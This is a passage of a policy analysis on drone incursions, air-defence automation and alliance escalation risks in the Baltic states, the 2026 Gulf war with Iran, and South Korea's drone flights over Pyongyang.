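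Software might have helped more with sorting objects on the radar. Lithuania's crisis centre recorded four drones that night and dozens of balloon detections in the region. With so few drones among the harmless objects, even a good classifier could have raised mostly false alarms. The balloons also led to restrictions on airport landings that affected about 470 passengers. The head of the crisis centre, Vilmantas Vitkauskas, said the night was probably the most restless in the country's history.

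Nobody knows whose drone it was, and without wreckage Lithuania could not identify the model. Premeneckas thought Russian electronic warfare might have diverted it from the Ukrainian attack, but said he had no confirmation.

### Who may order fire in peacetime?

According to RFE/RL (2025), each NATO member decides how to defend its own airspace, and in peacetime most prefer caution to shooting at once. But the Baltic states have no fighter jets, so their allies take turns patrolling for them. For such NATO missions, all members must agree on the rules of engagement in the North Atlantic Council. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who is always an American officer, then carries them out.

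The rules depend heavily on whether the intruder has a crew. In a Carnegie Endowment article (2025), Jaanika Merilo of the Estonian Academy of Security Sciences argued that, under the rules then in force, the pilots were right not to shoot at the Russian MiGs. She rejected the comparison with Turkey's 2015 shootdown, which happened in a combat zone after repeated warnings. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, an American officer named Davis puts the threshold for shooting down a drone much lower, whether or not it is armed. This matches the wargames in which players reacted far more calmly to losing a drone than to losing a crew.

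At its Ankara summit in July 2026, NATO changed its Baltic mission from air policing to air defence, with effect from August. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* describes this as moving the authority to engage from national capitals to SACEUR. Countries may still put conditions, known as caveats, on the use of their own jets, so Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, overstated the change when he said that "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button".

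It is also unclear how much authority changed hands. SACEUR already ran the old mission, and Großwald reports that NATO's command decided to fire in both of the spring shootdowns. The grounds for firing have changed more clearly. Pilots may now destroy "objects that pose a threat", according to Euromaidan Press's *NATO jets over the Baltics get authority to shoot down*.

In Snyder's terms, the arrangement eases the allies' fear of entrapment and the Baltic states' fear of abandonment. A Baltic government cannot order an Italian jet to fire, so it cannot use the mission to draw its allies into a conflict. It also no longer depends on a distant capital to approve a shot while a drone crosses its territory. But the protection may vary with the caveats of whichever country is on duty, and it depends on an American commander while American troops are leaving the Baltic states.

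Poland commands its own air force, and on 17 September 2026 its operational commander authorised F-16 pilots in advance to shoot down a fast-moving object if it crossed the border from Ukraine. The object came down near Yahodyn, four kilometres short of the border (Großwald, *Poland's Operational Commander Issues a Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for a Jet Drone*, 2026). Like an automatic setting, the order settled the decision in advance, but it covered only one object, which people were already watching.

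### What would automation change?

Latvia has begun to use a more automated weapon, the interceptor drone. At 2.30 a.m. on 27 November it issued an air alert for the Ludza district, on its eastern border, after a drone briefly entered its airspace. NATO jets took off, and Latvia's forces launched an interceptor drone (Latvia's Ministry of Defence, *Nacionālie bruņotie spēki informē par gaisa telpas apdraudējumu Ludzas un Balvu novados*). The interceptor flew back to its launch site, and the alert ended after 25 minutes. The military did not identify the intruding drone's origin or say whether it had been destroyed (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

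The ministry did not name the interceptor, but Latvia has fielded one that can return in this way. It is the BLAZE, made by the Latvian company Origin Robotics, whose head of marketing described an engagement to the Wilson Center:

1. A radar reports the target's position to the interceptor.
2. The interceptor's autopilot flies it to a place behind the target.
3. Its camera finds the target and locks on.
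4. The operator decides whether to attack.
5. If the answer is yes, the interceptor closes in by itself and detonates its warhead. If not, it disarms, flies home and lands on its tail.

The operator takes part in the most important decision, but by then the software has chosen the approach and picked out an object in the picture. BLAZE's ability to turn back is valuable in an ambiguous case, because a crew can launch it while still unsure and use the flight to find out more. A missile that a pilot has fired will come down somewhere, as one did in Biržai.

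Interceptors like this could also shift authority back towards small states. The Baltic governments depend on allied jets, but an interceptor drone belongs to the country that bought it. Unless that country places it under NATO command, its own officers will decide when to fire, and its allies will have less chance to stop a mistake.

Removing the operator would make the engagement faster but would leave harder problems, such as falling debris. Suppose an armed drone striking a city would do ten times as much harm as the debris from shooting it down there. Holding fire is then better if the chance of a strike is below one in ten. A drone sent off course by jamming is unlikely to come down in any particular place, whereas an attack drone aimed at the city is very likely to hit it. The right decision over Kaunas therefore depended on whose drone it was and what it was doing, which nobody knew.

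A classifier that could tell Ukrainian drones from Russian ones would help with this. But if defenders let Ukrainian-looking drones pass, Russia could copy their shape or follow their routes. Even a correctly identified Russian drone may not be part of an attack on NATO, because Ukrainian spoofing can divert it. This once sent a Russian Shahed into Latvia while it was on its way to a target in Ukraine.

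Shooting down a friendly country's drone has so far caused little political damage. After the shootdown over Estonia in May, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, apologised to his Estonian counterpart, according to LRT (2026), the Lithuanian public broadcaster. Estonia's military said it had wanted to limit the danger to civilians and infrastructure, and that reason applies whoever owns the drone. Automatically firing at any drone over empty countryside would therefore be less politically dangerous than it sounds, provided that the system never mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone.

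### Russian accusations and Baltic doubts

Russia has accused the Baltic states of letting Ukraine use their airspace for its strikes. The three governments rejected the accusation as groundless in a joint statement. The available evidence favours them. Officials in all three countries attribute the stray Ukrainian drones to Russian electronic warfare, and Ukraine has apologised. NATO has also shot down several of the drones, which a government secretly offering Ukraine a corridor would be unlikely to want.

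Even a false accusation can do damage by providing a justification for retaliation, and it is easier to sustain when a drone's origin is uncertain. On 11 November, while Lithuania was still unsure where the drone came from, *Истребители НАТО не смогли сбить беспилотник ВСУ* (2026), from the Russian outlet Lenta.ru, stated in its headline that NATO had failed to shoot down a drone of the Ukrainian armed forces. Readers could take this as proof that NATO was either incompetent or complicit. Records from sensors and interceptor cameras might help to refute such claims, if the allies were willing to reveal what their equipment can detect.

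If Russia struck a Baltic airfield or radar station and called it a reply to Ukrainian drones, the rest of NATO would have to decide whether to fight over a conflict that began outside the alliance. That prospect raises the fear of entrapment. The Baltic states would not have provoked the attack, so their allies would be entangled rather than entrapped, but the distinction would do little to reassure Italy or Spain.

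Baltic governments have the opposite worry. Whenever a stray drone crosses their territory unharmed, Moscow and their own voters may conclude that the allies will not act. The American withdrawals add to this worry. The governments therefore have a strong reason to want allied jets to visibly fire on such drones.

The allies have so far leaned towards reassurance. At Ankara they widened the pilots' mandate after two shootdowns. Naharnet's *NATO jets down drone over Lithuania* (2026) reports that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said in September that strikes close to allied territory would lead the alliance to increase its support for Ukraine. Snyder's theory predicts that such firmness will either deter Russia or provoke it. The incursions continued, but many were Ukrainian accidents that no signal to Moscow could have prevented, so they are weak evidence of whether Russia was deterred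 or provoked.

### How experts ranked the possible responses

The incidents so far have involved a few drones at a time. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, held a closed workshop there at which experts considered a much larger attack, as part of a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist (Kunertova, 2026, *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*). The scenario was a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by enough AI-enabled drones to overwhelm the defences.

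Participants ranked seven responses by how escalatory they seemed. Diplomacy and electronic warfare came first, often together. Conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and microwaves, came next. Participants saw economic sanctions as a tool for the months after the attack, not the day itself. They considered a nuclear weapon designed to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse the least likely and most escalatory response, and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

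The experts concluded that whether an attack uses AI matters little compared with its target, the damage and the casualties. They thought that an adversary's troops close to the border would seem more escalatory than a swarm of AI-guided drones. But they also thought that AI's speed and opacity could cause inadvertent escalation. It can be hard to tell whether a complex system has failed or been sabotaged, so a government may misjudge what has happened to its own defences.

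The workshop was a discussion among invited experts rather than an experiment, so it is evidence of what specialists expect, not of what governments would do. Participants also knew that the drones were attacking, whereas the main difficulty in the real incidents was telling whether they were. The high ranking of electronic warfare deserves particular caution. Jamming harms nobody directly, but Russian jamming and spoofing sent Ukrainian drones into the Baltic states. A Baltic jammer could likewise push a drone into a neighbouring ally or into Russia, whose government might take it for an attack.

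Kunertova recommends that allies agree in advance on what would trigger a response, and delegate authority to commanders for when there is no time to consult. The Ankara decision and Poland's order of 17 September are both steps toward this.

### Ukrainian teams and an automated border

In June 2026 Latvia signed a drone agreement with Ukraine, part of a wider one between Ukraine and the Nordic and Baltic states. Latvia's new prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said the agreement would allow Ukraine to share its know-how, allow joint production and bring what he called Ukrainian "drone warriors" to Latvia. Their experience matters more than any single piece of equipment, because Ukraine's crews face attack drones constantly and Latvia's have faced only a handful.

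Ukraine could also help identify drones, which is the hardest task for software. It knows which drones it has launched and roughly where they should be, so sharing this information with Latvian crews would make strays much easier to recognise. But Latvia would then know the routes of Ukrainian strikes on Russia before they arrived, which would partly support Moscow's accusation. Latvia could limit the exchange to drones that have already gone off course, but it would learn about them later.

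Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, dislikes the name "drone wall" for the border defences that the EU plans to help pay for. She describes them as layers of sensors, interceptors and electronic warfare, and wants cheap systems in place of the expensive missiles that jets fire. None of this requires a weapon that fires by itself. Jon Gruen, chief executive of the American company Fortem Technologies, expects that drones will eventually guard the border and destroy intruders without an operator. His company sells autonomous interceptors, so he has a commercial interest in this prediction.

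NATO's planned strip of uncrewed systems along the border raises the same issue. In peacetime, stray Ukrainian drones, balloons and lost aircraft would reach the strip first. A system left on its wartime setting would encounter these objects on most nights of a Ukrainian offensive. Occasionally one would be a crewed aircraft, and shooting it down could start a war. Commanders would therefore need a clear rule for who switches the strip to automatic fire, and on what evidence.

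Bronk proposes a less automated remedy, a multinational squadron of armed jet trainers. They would cost less to fly than front-line fighters and would save scarce air-to-air missiles for other targets. They would also keep a pilot near the drone, who could look at it and wait until it had passed a town before shooting. The squadron would react more slowly than an automatic battery on the border, but on 11 November the drone was within reach for more than an hour.

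## What did the 2026 Iran war show in the Gulf?

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran struck back at them and at the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. Samaan (2026), in *Gulf Security Strategies After the Iran War*, counts 1,372 missile and 4,415 drone attacks on these states in about six weeks. The Baltic states have never faced anything close to this, so the Gulf is a much harder test of automated defences and the alliances behind them.

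### Attacked without having joined

Samaan reports that Gulf diplomats tried to prevent the war, although Saudi Arabia's crown prince had privately urged an attack. The United States has formal bases in Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, and may use military facilities in the other three Gulf states. According to *American Bases in the Gulf* (Gause 2026), all the Gulf governments refused to let American forces launch attacks on Iran from their territory but allowed other uses, such as refuelling.

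Iran attacked the Gulf states anyway, hitting pipelines, hotels, airports and a desalination plant as well as the bases. *The Future of U.S. Bases in the Gulf* (Arayssi, 2026) reports that the strikes killed seven civilians and injured 106 in Kuwait alone.

The ban on launches may not have held. *Calculated Restraint* (Combined Strategic Analysis Group, 2026), a paper by international officers on the staff of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, states that some American strikes started from "regional bases". It does not name the bases, which may have been in Jordan or elsewhere outside the six monarchies. It also reports that American aircraft used Gulf airspace. Iran could therefore treat the hosts as participants even though they had banned launches.

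### Magnets or deterrents?

Some people in the Gulf now believe that American bases drew their countries into the war. Samaan agrees that the bases attracted attacks instead of deterring them. Iranian officials have cited the presence of American forces as one reason for the strikes.

Gause thinks this is too simple, because the bases are a result of the Gulf states' alignment with Washington, and Iran would have attacked such close partners even if they had hosted none. Iran wanted to hurt the world economy enough to make the United States stop, and the Gulf's oil and gas made it a good target. Arayssi adds that Iran hit Qatari gas terminals and Dubai's financial district, where there were no American troops.

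The distribution of the attacks gives Gause some support. The UAE has no formal American base, yet it reported 2,819 missiles and drones by 8 April, about 49 per cent of Samaan's total for all six states. But about 4,000 American troops were in the UAE before the war, twice as many as in Saudi Arabia, and the country lies just across the water from Iran. We cannot separate the effect of the troops from that of geography or wealth with these figures.

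Gause also argues that the bases deterred attacks for three decades. He counts only one attack by another state on any of the six Gulf states between the 1991 Gulf War and 2025, Iran's strike on Saudi oil facilities in 2019. Even when the United States joined Israel's war on Iran in June 2025, Iran's only strike in the Gulf was on the American air base in Qatar, and Iran signalled it in advance. Deterrence failed in 2026, he writes, because the United States was trying to overturn the status quo it had previously used its power to preserve, and an Iranian government that expected to be destroyed had little reason to hold back.

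The long peace does not prove that the bases deterred Iran, which may not have wanted to attack. But Gause's explanation, unlike the magnet theory, accounts for both the quiet decades and the war. It also implies that a base protects its host only while the patron is not planning a war of its own, and the host has little say in whether it does.

American forces had also evacuated many of the Gulf bases before the bombing began, according to a Washington Post report summarised in *US Considers Reducing Persian Gulf Military Presence After Iran War* (DeCamp, 2026). DeCamp writes for Antiwar.com, which campaigns against American wars, but the claim is plausible because a planned evacuation would be an ordinary precaution. The evacuation would have weakened any tripwire, because the host countries still had the targets on their soil but fewer American soldiers beside them.

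### How well did the Emirates defend themselves?

By 8 April the UAE had engaged 537 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,256 drones, according to defence ministry figures in Shephard's *Iran’s attacks on UAE have “accelerated” Edge’s plans* (2026). It engaged 17 of the ballistic missiles and 35 of the drones that day, the last before the attacks subsided.

Engaging a missile means firing at it or jamming it, which does not always stop it. Fainberg and Fadlon (2026), in *The UAE’s First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, put the interception rate above 95 per cent for both ballistic missiles and drones, while Arayssi gives about 92 per cent for missiles and 94 per cent for drones. If the ministry's totals cover everything Iran fired at the country, Arayssi's rates mean that about 43 ballistic missiles and 135 drones got through. At 95 per cent, the numbers are 27 and 113. Fainberg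 and Fadlon caution that wartime censorship makes the rates hard to verify.

The defences came from many countries. American THAAD batteries covered the highest altitudes, and Patriots, South Korean Cheongung launchers and Israeli Barak missiles worked below them. Russian Pantsir systems, fighter jets and Apache helicopters dealt with low-flying targets. Australia sent a radar aircraft. Fainberg and Fadlon also list Skyknight, from the state arms group EDGE, though according to the company it was not yet in service. They praise how well the layers worked together under pressure, but warn that equipment from different suppliers may use incompatible data links and command systems.

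Drones, Iran's cheapest weapons, caused the most lasting problem. They made up 80 per cent of the targets the UAE engaged, and Fainberg and Fadlon argue that Iran sent them more to use up costly interceptors than to break through. Arayssi reports that Gulf officials told the United States their stocks were so low that they had to choose which threats to let through. In March, Washington approved an emergency arms package of $8.46 billion for the UAE. Gulf crews did most of the shooting, so they were not free-riding in the usual sense, but they depended on the United States for more missiles.

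### What part did AI play?

The boldest claim about Emirati technology comes from EDGE, whose chief technology officer, Chaouki Kasmi, gave an interview for Khaleej Times' *UAE-made jammers stopped 85% of Iranian drones amid nearly 3,000 attacks* (2026). The article credits local jammers with neutralising more than 85 per cent of hostile drones.

By 4 May the UAE had counted 2,260 drones. If jammers had stopped 85 per cent of them, or about 1,920, only about 340 would have been left for jets, helicopters, guns and missiles. That is possible, but it fits poorly with Fainberg and Fadlon's account, in which mass drone attacks strained the defences and Ukraine sent 201 military advisers to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar in March. The claim may include drones that a jammer affected before another weapon shot them down, or drones that a jammer pushed off course but that still landed somewhere,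 as happened in Latvia. EDGE sells these jammers abroad and earns 70 per cent of its revenue from exports.

Kasmi describes a real use of AI in EDGE's command platform, which combines radar, cameras and radio detection. After each engagement, engineers cleaned and labelled the data, retrained the models and sent them back to the units. A request might arrive at 4 p.m., and a second team would install the update before 10 the next morning. The war thus ended the peacetime shortage of training data within days.

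Eighteen hours leaves little time for testing, however. A model retrained on last night's drones may get worse at recognising objects it used to handle, such as light aircraft. Such faults may have gone unnoticed during the war, because most objects in the sky were hostile and, as Kasmi recalls, few airliners were coming in. The same model could produce many more false alarms once normal traffic returned.

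His account also goes further than that of EDGE's chief executive, who spoke of AI mainly as a help in design and planning. Neither man has said what the models decided, which could be anything from how to label a radio signal to which drones to jam. The ministry's totals do not show how many launches a person approved, how often crews used automatic modes, or whether the defences ever fired at something harmless. The UAE's record is therefore good evidence that layered air defence works, but it shows little about AI's contribution.

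### Three American jets over Kuwait

The war's best-known air defence accident happened at 7.03 a.m. on 2 March, its third day, when Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters supporting the campaign against Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. Kuwait acknowledged the mistake, and CENTCOM thanked Kuwaiti forces for their help.

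Many people took "air defenses" to mean a missile battery on the ground. Kuwait has Patriots, the system whose automatic mode had contributed to the loss of an American jet in 2003. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait* (2026) presented the 2026 loss as a warning about AI. It cited a general consensus that a Patriot was responsible, and linked the case to that week's dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over autonomous weapons. The article acknowledged that the cause might be software, human error or both, and gave no evidence that AI was involved.

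The Wall Street Journal had already published a different explanation on 3 March. Citing three people familiar with initial reports, it wrote that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. The shootdown came as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. One of the drones struck a base and killed six Americans.

Rogoway (2026), writing for the defence site TWZ, could not confirm the report but found that the damage was consistent with it. Video showed one F-15E spinning down with its engines on fire and its tail fins gone. A large missile fired from the ground usually does more damage than that, and it would be surprising for all six people to survive three such hits. Small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind would explain both the damage and the survivals. They would also explain why the crews did not evade them, since a missile that only senses heat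 gives no radar warning.

Another video, which appeared on 6 March, seems to show the F/A-18 and a burning F-15E close together in the same frame, though TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) notes that nobody had authenticated it. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that in such a shot the pilot selects the missile, the radar locks on to a target almost at once, and the aircraft displays a cue to shoot, but the missile leaves only when the pilot pulls the trigger. The automation in this sequence finds and follows a target but does not decide to fire. The former pilot could imagine someone launching by accident once, but not three times.

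Why a pilot would make the same mistake three times at close range is still unclear. The former pilot's least implausible suggestion was that a ground controller had directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that the pilot then saw what he expected to see. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots made a similar mistake when they shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq after looking at them, killing 26 people. Kuwait's pilots also had reason to expect enemy aircraft, since a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers heading for Al Udeid air base the same week. One commentator wondered whether the pilot had fired deliberately, which TWZ considered possible but hard to believe.

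Iran has offered its own explanation for the shootdowns. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) describes a television interview from 17 June with three men who said they had bombed Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait, in two old F-5 jets. They claimed to have flown below 50 feet without using their radios, and to have confused the Kuwaitis so badly that one of them shot down the American jets. CENTCOM's mention of Iranian aircraft makes a raid plausible. But the men hid their faces and wore no insignia, and state television had a strong motive to present an allied accident as an Iranian success. The men also said the raid took place on the second day of the war, 1 March, but the American jets were shot down the next morning, Kuwaiti time.

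The official inquiry has not settled how three US F-15Es came to be destroyed by friendly fire. In March, CENTCOM declined to discuss press reports because the investigation was under way, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). In late September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) said that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the jets only as destroyed by friendly fire. Such inquiries can be slow. A US Navy cruiser shot down a US jet over the Red Sea in December 2024, and Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported a year later that the published findings included rushed training and faulty equipment.

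On present evidence, a pilot fired at the F-15Es from within sight of them. Software could still have contributed earlier, for instance by showing a ground controller the wrong label, but no public evidence supports that or rules it out. The commentators who blamed AI had assumed what kind of weapon Kuwait used and inferred the cause from that. Ruling out a software error because a pilot fired would be just as hasty. To judge what automation did, investigators need records of what each screen displayed and who gave which order, as they had for the USS Vincennes.

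The explanation for the loss of an American F-16 in December was similarly vague. CENTCOM said the pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on the 4th because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). That phrase leaves unclear whether a pilot, a controller or a computer chose the target.

### Did good defences keep the Gulf states out?

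A government that can stop most missiles has less need to strike back, so capable defences might have let the Gulf states stay out of the war. The same defences might also have made those states bolder, as moral hazard theory predicts.

At first the Gulf governments seemed to be staying out. In May the Combined Strategic Analysis Group listed nine reasons for their restraint, including Iran's proximity, the cost of war to oil exporters, public hostility to fighting alongside Israel, and doubt about American promises. The group's officers thought that the United States would defend its own forces first, Israel second and the Gulf states last. They also noted that the April ceasefire might have come from American talks with Iran in which the Gulf states had little part. The governments held back because they felt exposed, and none of the nine reasons was confidence in air defence.

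The paper says only that the Gulf states had not "publicly" joined. In July Bahrain and Kuwait secretly sent jets to attack drone and missile sites in Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Bahrain, Kuwait secretly sent fighter jets to strike Iran this month*. The Russian state outlet Vesti.ru (2026), also citing the Journal, reports that the UAE had already struck Iran several times early in the war, and that in July it supplied intelligence about targets and protected the other two countries' aircraft. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the governments had good reasons to keep such raids quiet.

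If the report is right, strong defences did not keep the UAE out of the fighting. The UAE had the best-documented defences and also struck first, but this does not show that its defences made it bolder. Iran attacked it most, so anger or fear would explain the strikes equally well. The reported targets suggest a third motive. Destroying a drone in its depot costs far less than shooting it down over Dubai, and Gulf crews were short of interceptors. A government may therefore attack because its defences are running out rather than because it trusts them.

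The UAE was also talking to Iran. In June, senior security officials from the two countries held their first face-to-face meeting since the war began, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran, UAE officials hold first ‘face-to-face meeting’ since war*, 2026). The July raids did not end the attacks. On 2 September, *UAE condemns Iran's 'hostile attacks' across region* (Vujanovic, 2026) reported new Iranian strikes on Bahrain, Kuwait, Jordan and Iraqi Kurdistan.

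The United States drew its Gulf partners into danger, and there is no sign that AI had much to do with it. Governments decided to go to war, chose the targets and ordered the raids. Iran's drones mattered because they were cheap and numerous.

### Israeli crews and Ukrainian advisers

The war also led the Gulf states to seek help from countries other than the United States. Israel supplied the UAE with an Iron Dome battery, a surveillance system and a version of its Iron Beam laser. On 4 May an Israeli crew reportedly used the Iron Dome to shoot down an Iranian missile over the Emirates, according to RUSI's *Iran War Grew UAE–Israel Security Ties* (2026). Iran denied carrying out any attack.

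RUSI warns that this help ties the UAE more closely to Israel's wars, because Iran is unlikely to distinguish between Emirati self-defence and membership of an alliance against it. Sending an Israeli crew creates a stronger tie than selling the system would. If an Iranian missile killed Israeli soldiers in the Emirates, Israel would have a reason to retaliate, and Iran might respond by attacking the Emirates again. An imported system that Emiratis operated themselves would carry less of this risk, but training takes time, and the UAE needed protection at once.

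Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar drew on Ukraine's experience by signing defence agreements that cover counter-drone systems and ten years of Gulf investment in Ukrainian arms firms. Working with Ukraine brings fewer political complications than working with Israel, because Ukraine has no comparable quarrel with the Gulf states' neighbours. But Ukraine is at war with Russia, so the Gulf states may find it harder to stay neutral in that war.

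France sent Rafale fighters to the UAE, and South Korea sped up deliveries of its Cheongung launchers. Samaan concludes that small and middle powers may often be more useful partners than the United States, whose Patriot and THAAD batteries were too expensive and too few to protect whole countries. But this help added to American support rather than replacing it. Samaan sees no other state that could take over Washington's role, and an adviser to the UAE's president said in April that his country would "double down" on its relationship with the United States.

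The choice also depends on a country's size. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have modern forces and can plan for fewer American troops, but Kuwait and Bahrain can hardly imagine their security without them. The six Gulf states also can't easily replace the United States by relying on one another. Before the war, Saudi jets had bombed UAE-backed forces in Yemen, and Qatar had not forgotten its neighbours' boycott of 2017–2021.

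### Will the American bases return?

The April ceasefire held only partly. On 26 June, for example, American aircraft hit missile and drone storage sites and coastal radars in Iran, a day after an Iranian attack drone struck a Singapore-flagged merchant ship, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Strikes Iran in Response to Attack on Commercial Vessel* (2026). The bases therefore stayed under threat while Washington debated whether to repair them.

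By August the United States had moved soldiers and aircraft from the Gulf to Israel, Jordan and places farther away, according to The Straits Times' *Are America's vast Gulf bases worth rebuilding?* (2026). The Washington Post reported that month that some officials saw a chance to rethink the damaged bases instead of rebuilding them. *US weighs shrinking military footprint in Middle East* (Ben Ari, 2026) notes that one proposal, to put some forces in Israel, worried people in Washington who feared Israeli spying. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, supported at least discussing a move westward, according to a source cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon weighs scaling back US military presence in Gulf*.

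Distance from Iran has given bases only limited protection. DeCamp reports that Iranian strikes on bases in Jordan killed at least three American soldiers and injured more than 100. In September, another strike there lightly damaged eight F-15s and severely damaged an A-10 attack aircraft.

In November, Washington still had not decided which of its Gulf bases were worth the cost of defending and repairing. AGSI's *U.S. Bases in the Gulf Have Lost Their Sanctuary* (2026), an analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, argues that it must make that choice. The US Navy's base in Bahrain was so badly damaged that ships were using Diego Garcia, more than 2,000 miles away in the Indian Ocean. The Pentagon put the damage to its bases at $5 billion or more.

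A smaller American presence would remove one of Iran's stated reasons for attacking the host states, but also whatever protection the soldiers gave as a tripwire. Arayssi proposes rotating forces through the region or basing them offshore, while American firms and trainers continue to support Gulf air defences. CENTCOM already runs a cell at Al Udeid that combines partners' radar data into one picture. Such links could outlast the garrisons and would keep the hosts involved in any American campaign that used the data.

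Interceptors may be the scarcest item. AGSI reports that the war used up an estimated half to two-thirds of the American stock of certain types, which could take at least five years to replace. That leaves fewer for America's allies in the Western Pacific.

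## How do the risks differ in East Asia?

America's partners in East Asia are all close to a nuclear-armed adversary, as the Baltic states are, and some are as close to large missile forces as the Gulf states are to Iran. But they have no common alliance. Japan, South Korea and the Philippines each have a separate treaty with the United States, Taiwan has none, and none of the four has promised to defend another. They also have no equivalent of NATO's council where they could agree on common rules of engagement.

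They also have very little time. A ballistic missile on its most efficient path takes roughly √(2*R*/*g*) seconds to fly *R* metres, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. It would take about three and a half minutes to fly the 200 kilometres from Pyongyang to Seoul and about nine to fly the 1,300 kilometres to Tokyo. The formula ignores the Earth's curvature and the time the engine burns, but it is accurate enough for a rough comparison. NATO jets followed the drone over Lithuania for more than an hour.

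### Drones over Pyongyang

In October 2024 North Korea accused South Korea of flying drones over Pyongyang three times that month to drop propaganda leaflets. South Korea's defence ministry would neither confirm nor deny the claim. Military intelligence officers later told parliament, behind closed doors, that South Korean drones had entered the North, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean ex-president Yoon's trial begins over Pyongyang drone allegations*.

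An internal military report recorded at least ten drone flights between October and mid-November, according to Asia Business Daily's *Contract Signed Between ADD and KAI Just One Month After Presidential Order*. On 3 October, two drones took off ten minutes apart at about 2 a.m. from a South Korean island near the North's coast. They flew past an official residence of North Korean leader Kim Jong Un and returned at around 6 a.m. At least one drone crashed during these missions, and North Korea published photographs of the wreckage.

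On 12 June 2026 a Seoul court ruled that former President Yoon Suk Yeol had approved the drone flights to provoke the North into an armed attack, or at least to create a security crisis. He wanted grounds for the martial law he declared in December 2024, which parliament overturned within hours. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 years in prison in drone infiltration case* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the defendants set out to "incite North Korea and induce a provocation". The court sentenced Yoon and his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years each for aiding the enemy and abusing their power.

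Yoon's lawyers argued that he had not ordered the flights, and that the flights were in any case self-defence against the rubbish-filled balloons that North Korea was sending south (Vaid, 2026, *South Korea's Yoon gets 30 years for sending drones north*). The judges doubted the self-defence argument because some flights took place when no balloons were coming, and the balloon threat had clearly weakened by then.

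The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Kim Myung-soo, and others kept opposing the operation while the minister repeatedly ordered it to go ahead, according to Financial News' *Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years in First Trial Over 'Pyongyang Drone' Allegations* (2026). The judges therefore did not count the North's restraint in the defendants' favor. NK News' *ROK military chief defends refusal to confirm drone intrusion into North Korea* reports that in public the admiral defended the military's silence and denied that it had tried to manufacture a threat. An ally relying on his public statements would not have known about the dispute.

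최 (2026), in *계엄 명분 만들려 北에 무인기 투입"…윤석열, 이적 혐의 1심 징역 30년*, reports that the general who ran the drone unit apparently did not know about the plan for martial law. People decided on every flight, so by the usual test the drones were under full human control. That control offered no protection because the people at the top wanted North Korea to react, and those below them either did not know why they were sending the drones or could not refuse.

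On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court cut Yoon's sentence to 23 years after deciding that the two charges amounted to one offence. It upheld the finding about motive and called the plan "highly reprehensible", according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). But it interpreted the charge of aiding the enemy more narrowly. It ruled that the risk of a clash alone did not count as actual harm to military interests, and that prosecutors had not proved that the defendants meant to leak secrets such as flight routes, according to 박's *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다* (2026). It upheld the conviction because it found that the operation had harmed the military in other ways. On the day of the ruling it was unclear whether either side would appeal again.

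The narrower reading would make it harder to bring this charge against a future leader who risks war but happens to avoid it. Prosecutors had told the appeal court that Yoon risked anything from a local clash to all-out war, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case* (2026).

### What the drones changed

North Korea put artillery brigades near the border on alert and blew up roads that linked it to the South. Michigan Public's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* reports that tensions rose sharply but no military clash followed.

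The risk was still serious, partly because the drones flew near the leader's residence. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces, so mistaking a drone there for such an attack could lead to nuclear use. These drones carried leaflets, but the North could not rule out that the next one would carry explosives.

The drones used in this gamble were cheap. South Korea had paid 3.22 billion won for 100 of them with launchers and ground equipment, or about 32 million won (roughly $25,000) per aircraft. The defence research agency had planned to use them as flying targets, and gave them to the drone command free of charge. An army report had judged the model unsuitable for reconnaissance or combat because it was noisy and easy to see on radar, but those faults mattered little if the purpose was to be noticed.

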